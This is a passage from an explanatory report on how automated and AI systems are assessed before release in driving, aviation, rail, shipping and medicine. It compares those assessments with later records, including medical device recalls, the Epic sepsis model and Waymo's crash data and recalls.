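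When the regulation takes effect, it does not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it from that date. For the others, the main consequence is mutual recognition, which means they accept approvals granted by other countries that apply the regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the EU, Japan and South Korea among those that use this system.

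Mutual recognition saves makers from repeating the same assessment in every country, but a lenient authority can then affect road safety in other countries. The regulation sets requirements for the competence of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also applied to authorities that merely receive approvals, Britain replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

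The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that the UN regulation will bind the EU under international law, but that European law can incorporate UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules. The EU already has a separate route for driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets requirements for ordinary traffic, emergencies, failures and the edges of the operating domain.

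The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the separate 1998 agreement is expected to start a domestic process to adopt some or all of the regulation, and to tell WP.29 why if it finds it can't. Sidley writes that the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own rules.

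### Why rely on a safety case instead of a driving test?

The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This choice makes sense because a lorry that drives itself only on motorways needs different tests from a taxi that drives itself only in a city centre, and no committee could write a list for every operating domain. Makers could also tune their software to the tests on a published list.

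Siddartha Khastgir, a University of Warwick professor whose group contributed research to the rules, considers the safety case one of the rules' most important features. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, Khastgir (2026) also welcomes their technology-neutral approach and their provision for learning from vehicles in use.

The drawback is that two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper mainly about weapon systems, makes the related complaint that regulation of automated driving lacks conceptual clarity about safety, and that this is an obstacle to bringing such systems to market. A few compulsory tests, such as an emergency stop for a pedestrian, could supplement the safety case and would at least give authorities some results to compare.

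Some of the assessment provisions also need correcting. In September 2026, Britain identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An authority therefore might not know how to check a duty that the manufacturer clearly has. The official guidance should help, though it cannot add obligations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), so the first applications could arrive before the guidance is final.

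The drafting group also left remote assistance for later. This matters for driverless taxis, which may rely on a person in a control room when they cannot find a way past an obstacle. If the connection fails or the person gives bad advice, the car may be stranded or drive into danger. A thorough safety case would cover both failures, but the rules need to require every maker to consider them.

Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Engineers cannot easily explain or reproduce such a model's decisions, so the maker may be unable to establish the root cause of a crash during testing. That would make it hard to meet SAE's proposed rule on such crashes. Japan wants the group to identify the issues before considering specific requirements.

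The Netherlands has suggested a different addition, an audited AI management system covering training data, testing, changes and monitoring. It could remove the need for a new approval for every model update, which would suit companies that release software every few weeks. But an audit of the process could still miss a bad release, such as the one behind Waymo's school bus violations.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motorsport, supports the new rules but considers them a beginning. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argues that the rules do not definitively validate the technology and that regulators should revise them as evidence from the road accumulates. Ammirati also points out that a vehicle may drive well in tests while an ordinary owner misunderstands when to take over.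 This concern applies mainly to private cars that need a person to take over, since a taxi passenger does not operate the vehicle.

### What do the United States, Britain and China require?

In the **United States**, the UN approach does not fit easily into federal law, because NHTSA's vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and whether an argument is convincing is a matter of judgment. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to adapt several standards to vehicles without manual controls. The changes would remove obstacles to selling such vehicles, but would not add tests of how they drive.

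NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. Possible topics include safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance.

In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace state rules with a clearer federal framework. Whether assessment would become stricter depends on what replaces the state rules. If Congress removed state permits without creating a federal review, companies would face fewer checks before release than they do now in California.

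California requires permits for automated vehicles in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without a safety driver, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit, which gives the state a quicker remedy than waiting for a federal recall.

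In April 2025 the DMV proposed that companies complete at least 50,000 test miles with a car before moving to the next stage. By the rule of three, driving this far without a crash would show only that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so on average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, about 32 times as far, to show that it matched human drivers. The requirement could expose an obviously unready car, but a company would need other evidence to show that its car was as safe as a human driver.

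In **Britain**, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation to type approval. The government must publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle's journeys.

The Act also addresses the risk, raised by Ammirati, of blaming the user for the system's mistakes. A person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while an authorised system is in control. The government announced plans in 2025 to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow some passenger services earlier, and in June 2026 Khastgir expected the first trials later that year.

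**China** requires government approval before a car can be sold. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two models that can drive themselves under limited conditions, with a person ready to take over. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in heavy traffic on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the cities where they operate.

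According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the global draft, with "additional and more detailed provisions". More detail should make manufacturers' results easier to compare. It could also encourage manufacturers to concentrate on the situations in the rules, so assessors would still need to test unexpected ones.

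### How does aviation match the evidence to the danger?

Aviation authorities approve both an aircraft's design and the organisation that designs it. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, requires design organisations to have a management system that covers safety and design assurance. The UN vehicle rules similarly require car makers to have an audited safety management system.

Engineers then grade each aircraft function by the worst effect its failure could have. The grade sets a maximum failure probability for the function and an assurance level for its software. The objectives in the table come from DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

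| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate on a large airliner | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft with many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: injuries or a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
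| Minor: a slight reduction in safety | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The software level determines how thoroughly engineers must specify, review and test the program, much as the ASIL does for cars. They do not have to measure a software failure rate of one in a billion hours, which Butler and Finelli showed to be impractical. At level A, someone other than the author must check much of the work. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own.

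Suppose a learned model finds the runway in camera images. If it guides the aircraft to the ground in fog with no backup, an error could destroy the aircraft, so the model needs level A. If it only warns pilots when their instruments and the camera disagree, an error may be classed as only major or minor. Designers could therefore greatly reduce the evidence they need by giving the model a smaller role, as long as false warnings would not lead pilots to abandon safe landings at a dangerous moment.

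DO-178C does not suit the model itself. A conventional program has many branches, and engineers can check whether their tests have run them all. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a test with one image may run nearly all its code without showing whether it would recognise a different runway. Engineers also have to trace conventional code to the requirements it fulfils, but they cannot do this for each of a model's millions of learned numbers.

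EASA set out its approach, called "learning assurance", in a 2024 concept paper. Developers define the conditions in which the model must work and show that their data cover those conditions. They then test the model on separate data, estimate how well it will perform on new inputs, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. The approach resembles AMLAS but adds requirements on explanations and on how people work with the system.

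The concept paper sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 acts much more independently. The detailed guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, which also cover only those two levels. The rules are also meant to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation, where the Act does not apply directly.

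A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has been drafting a more detailed process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers models that developers train before installation and that do not keep learning in flight. This restriction makes assessment much easier, because the aircraft flies with the same version of the model that passed the tests.

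Under either proposal, the main uncertainty remains that nobody yet knows whether careful learning assurance would make learned models as reliable as conventional level A software. Engineers trust level A for conventional software partly because such software has flown for decades, and learned models have no comparable record in functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Using learned models first to assist, where a pilot or conventional equipment can correct an error, is a reasonable way to gain experience with them.

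### What about trains and ships?

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but most of them don't have to detect people or other vehicles in their path, which is the hardest task for a driverless taxi. Fences, tunnels and often platform doors keep people off the track, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. An AI that watches for people or fallen trees on an open railway has a much harder problem to solve.

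European rail law has a common method for assessing the safety of significant changes to a railway. The organisation proposing the change must identify the hazards and justify each risk by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already accepted as safe, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body checks the work. If a technical failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, its risk does not have to be reduced further when the failure occurs no more than once per billion operating hours.

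There is little established practice for approving the obstacle detector. The railway could require it to match a human driver, but a driver at full speed often sees an obstacle too late to stop, so a detector that did no better would not prevent many collisions. The railway could get more benefit by using the detector as an extra safeguard and leaving the signalling unchanged, so that the signalling would still keep trains apart if the detector missed an obstacle.

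Ships need approval from the country whose flag they fly, which usually relies on classification societies for technical inspections. Many international rules assume that a crew is on board to keep watch, fight fires and repair equipment. If a ship has no crew, its designers must show how remote staff or automatic systems will do each of these jobs, including when the ship loses its connection to shore.

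The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has developed a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. It sets goals, such as safe navigation, and leaves designers to justify how their ship achieves them. Designers must define the conditions in which the ship will operate and assess the risks, including those of switching between automatic and human control.

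The timetable the IMO agreed in 2025 called for a voluntary code in May 2026, then a period for gathering experience. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Until then, each flag state decides how much evidence it requires, so two similar ships could face quite different assessments.

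## Do assessments made before release predict what happens afterwards?

An assessment made before release is useful only if the systems that do well in it are also safer in use. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because few developers publish what they predicted. Researchers have instead compared the evidence behind medical devices with later recalls, and developers' accuracy figures with results at hospitals. They have also compared the crash rates of driverless taxis with those of human drivers.

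### Do makers recall poorly tested devices more often?

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Almost 97% of the devices went their first year without a recall.

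Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices. Makers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. The researchers also estimated the chance that a typical device (a radiology machine with built-in AI and no reported problems) would be recalled within a year, adjusting for other differences between devices.

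| Clinical study in the public documents | Devices | Recalled | Adjusted chance of a recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Before adjustment, makers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. After adjustment, most of the difference disappears and the intervals overlap almost completely. For devices with unclear documents, the adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as a risk factor, because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real.

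The two studies differ mainly in that Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware, while Lee and colleagues did not. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. If scanners with built-in AI are less likely to have a clinical study, then comparing devices with and without one partly compares scanners with software, so Lee and colleagues' figure of 2.8 may be too high.

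Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that people reported after release, so their adjusted figures may be too low. If poor testing leads to a confusing product, which leads to complaints and then to a recall, adjusting for the complaints would hide part of the harm done by poor testing. Their method also pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices.

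Neither study adjusted for both hardware and the type of company. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The studies also aren't independent, because both took their devices from the FDA's list and most of the devices must be the same. They show that makers more often recall devices that have no published studies, but not that running a study would prevent a recall.

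### How well do recalls measure harm?

Recalls are a poor measure of whether the AI in a device harmed anyone. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by cause. Software design accounted for 42%, and companies were still investigating 23%. At least 15 recalls resulted from faulty or mixed-up materials or poor control of production, problems that no test of the AI would have revealed. A "software design" recall can involve an ordinary bug in how a screen displays a patient's name, and the FDA's public data rarely include enough detail to tell whether the AI was at fault.

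A recall also depends on somebody noticing the problem, so counting recalls can make a product with hidden faults look safer than one with obvious faults. If software that reads scans crashed every Monday, users would complain within weeks. Software that missed 15% of bleeds could stay in use for years, because a hospital would find the problem only by comparing the software's output with the final diagnoses.

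The number of recalls also depends on how companies behave. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch products too quickly. But large companies also sell more units, hear from more users and may have more staff to investigate complaints. Any of these could lead to more recalls even if their products are no worse. The count also excludes faults that companies fix in routine updates without calling them recalls.

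Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, slightly more than had reports of software problems. Developers would not find these usage problems by testing accuracy on stored scans, but they might find them with a usability study.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model?

A model's accuracy is easier to compare before and after release than the harm it causes. The best-known comparison involves a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

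Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

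Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but thought a definition based only on billing codes was too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, without giving any useful warning.

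The model's results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies. Epic's figures were therefore achievable, but near the top of that range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that outside results for several of Epic's models were also lower and more variable than the company's own.

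Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. In February 2025 Epic told researchers that this version had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues then analysed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). At each health system, they set the alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

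| Health system | AUC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The second version did about as well as Epic had said, and better at two of the four systems. The original scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems. This is good evidence that a developer's figures can predict results elsewhere if the developer and the hospital define the outcome similarly and the hospital tunes the model first.

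Even an accurate AUC doesn't measure how useful the model will be to a hospital. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detected 60% of the rest, it detected only about 42% of all cases. Staff at the four systems would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

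The results may also slightly overstate performance, because the hospitals were already acting on the alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. However, the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions.

In August 2025, four years after the 2021 results, more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

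### How often do driverless taxis crash?

Waymo has by far the largest public record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
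| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |

The intervals are based on Waymo's crash counts of about 3, 183 and 80. They account for chance variation in those counts but not for errors in the human crash rates.

Waymo's peer-reviewed studies cover fewer miles but agree with these results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. One found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the other found after 56.7 million miles that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The early result therefore predicted the later one well, even though Waymo had since expanded to new cities and changed its software many times.

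*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also provides a partial check on Waymo's analysis. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes and compares their mix of crash types with human drivers' mix. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, as Waymo's figures would suggest. The method doesn't use mileage data, so it can't show how often the cars crash.

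Human drivers don't report every crash, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries, so the other two reductions may be understated. But the reduction in serious crashes could instead be overstated, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can get the police report. It counted three serious crashes, and three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo's cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the figures exclude freeways. But the gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers is too large for these problems to explain, and on city streets the cars are clearly involved in fewer injury crashes.

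This shows that Waymo released safe cars, but not how well it predicted their crash rates. Waymo forecasts crash rates by severity before each release but doesn't publish the forecasts. The closest thing to a public forecast is a study in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later road record is consistent with this, but it covers different cities and mostly less severe crashes, so it is only a loose test of the simulation.

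### Which failures did the tests miss?

A car with a low overall crash rate can still handle specific situations badly. An assessment can miss such a situation because the engineers never listed the hazard, listed it but didn't test it, or tested it and misjudged the result. Companies don't publish their full hazard lists, so the last column of this table is an inference from public accounts.

| Failure | What the car did | Where the assessment probably went wrong |
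|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Never listed, or listed but not tested |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then set off too early | Listed, but not tested well enough in the new release |
| Waymo, school buses, after the fix | Continued to pass some stopped buses | Tested and misjudged |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Detected deep water and only slowed down | Listed, but the response on fast roads was untested or misjudged |
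| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Drove past closure signs and between cones | Listed, but not tested in enough forms |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, after the fix | Entered closed lanes again | Tested and misjudged |

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise paused its operations, and regulators accused it of withholding video of the dragging, as Hawkins (2023) recounts in *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles*.

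An engineering review for Cruise later found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, so the engineers had evidently considered what the car should do next. It isn't public whether they had considered that a person might be under the car. Applying STPA to the command "pull over" could have led them to this possibility, although it is easier to see in hindsight.

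Road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would have to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash.

Waymo clearly knew that school buses were a hazard, because its cars normally stopped for them. Monitoring found the fault in the August 2025 release fairly quickly. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the first known event was on 22 September 2025, engineers identified the cause in October, and every car had the fix by 17 November.

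The report states that Waymo installed the fix "following successful validation". But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after the software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there in January 2026.

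The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of the reported ones came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix was almost a year, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had cut the rate by four-fifths. Waymo told Axios that it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, which could be true, since many human drivers pass the buses illegally. The school district wanted the incidents to stop, so Waymo's test may have measured the right thing against a target that the district would not accept.

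The record on **closed freeway lanes** is worse, because Waymo decided at least twice that its cars could safely return to freeways and was wrong both times. The recall report to NHTSA gives the sequence:

1. In April 2026, in six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.
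2. Waymo restricted freeway driving again after seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May.
3. In June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority. It began to return to freeways on 25 June.

More incidents followed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

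Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes that month, and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. It was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

In two of these cases, the software balanced two reasonable aims incorrectly. It gave too much weight to keeping out of the way of a priority vehicle around school buses, and sometimes to avoiding other hazards on freeways. The car on the flooded road also detected the danger but continued. A developer that tests each hazard separately could miss such failures, so stress tests should include situations in which two safety rules conflict.

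The crash comparison would not have revealed the freeway problem either, because it excludes freeways and the problem caused no crashes. Waymo's overall safety assessment therefore seems to have been right about injuries on city streets but wrong several times about specific behaviour.

### What can operators of critical infrastructure learn?

Power grids, water systems and nuclear plants have too few AI systems, and too few accidents, for similar comparisons between assessments made before release and what happened afterwards. A grid operator that waited for blackouts would learn almost nothing about whether it had correctly assessed an AI system that gives advice on running the grid. It can check its predictions about smaller events much more often.

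Each plan from the grid adviser includes a forecast of how much power every line will carry, which the operator can compare with the measured load the next day. After 300 days without a serious error, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below about 1% a day, provided that the days were independent and the software did not change.

The N-1 calculation is harder to check because lines rarely fail. But maintenance crews regularly switch lines off, and each time engineers can compare the simulator's forecast for that outage with what happens on the other lines. They should do this for the kinds of outage they rely on the simulator to assess, because a simulator that is accurate in mild weather may not be accurate during a winter peak.

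The Waymo recalls also show the value of counting events that harm nobody. Waymo and its regulators could identify the freeway problem before a crash because they recorded each time a car entered a closed lane. A water company could likewise count each time a conventional controller rejects a chlorine dose that the AI requested. A rising count would be a warning even if the water stayed safe. The operator should also test a fix on variations of the original problem, because Waymo's April measures for planned closures did not stop cars from driving between cones in May.

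Pooling records would help, because a year of daily forecasts from each of the 13 grid operators with switching tools would give about 4,700 days of results. The operators would first need to agree on what counts as an error, such as an overload lasting more than 15 minutes. They could share the results with a regulator or each other, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

### What would a fair test of prediction need?

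To test whether assessments predict what happens after release, developers would have to record numerical predictions beforehand. For example, a developer could predict that a scan reader will miss between 5% and 9% of bleeds at a particular type of hospital. A claim such as "the scan reader is safe" is too vague to check. If the developer calls these ranges 95% intervals, about 19 out of 20 should contain the actual rate. If 5 or more out of 20 were wrong, the developer would almost certainly be overconfident, since accurate 95% intervals would produce that many misses only about 0.3% of the time.

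Each prediction should also state the software version and the operating domain. Otherwise, a developer could blame a bad result on an update or an unusual group of patients. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model only partly met this standard, because Epic gave them to the researchers before the analysis but after the hospitals had started using the model.

Outcomes need to be defined the same way before and after release. The dispute over the first sepsis model was partly about the definition of sepsis. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi company's crash rate, counted per car, with a human rate counted per crash would make the robotaxis look twice as dangerous as they are.

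Checking whether an assessment predicts later performance requires data on the systems that failed it, which is the hardest data to get. Suppose an authority assesses 200 AI products that read scans for bleeds and approves 100 of them, and 10 of the approved products later turn out to miss too many bleeds. If 60 of the rejected products would have done the same, the assessment was very useful. If only 10 would have, it was no better than choosing at random. The recall studies can't show which is the case because they include only devices that the FDA authorised.

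Researchers occasionally publish assessments of systems that perform badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested, and its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. Nobody should put such a system on public roads to check the estimate.

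Researchers can get some of this information safely. A hospital could run rejected scan readers in a silent trial alongside approved ones and compare how many bleeds each misses. A grid operator could log a rejected adviser's suggestions without following them. A safety driver could supervise driving systems that only just failed, although the driver's interventions would make it harder to know what the car would have done alone. Comparing products just above and just below the pass mark would be especially useful, because it would show whether the authority had set the mark sensibly.

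Researchers would also have to account for changes that the assessment causes. If a test predicts that a taxi will handle floods badly and the company keeps it off roads that flood, the predicted accidents will not happen. Researchers who only counted accidents would mistake the prediction for a false alarm. The company should therefore record the original prediction, the change it made and a new prediction for the version it released.
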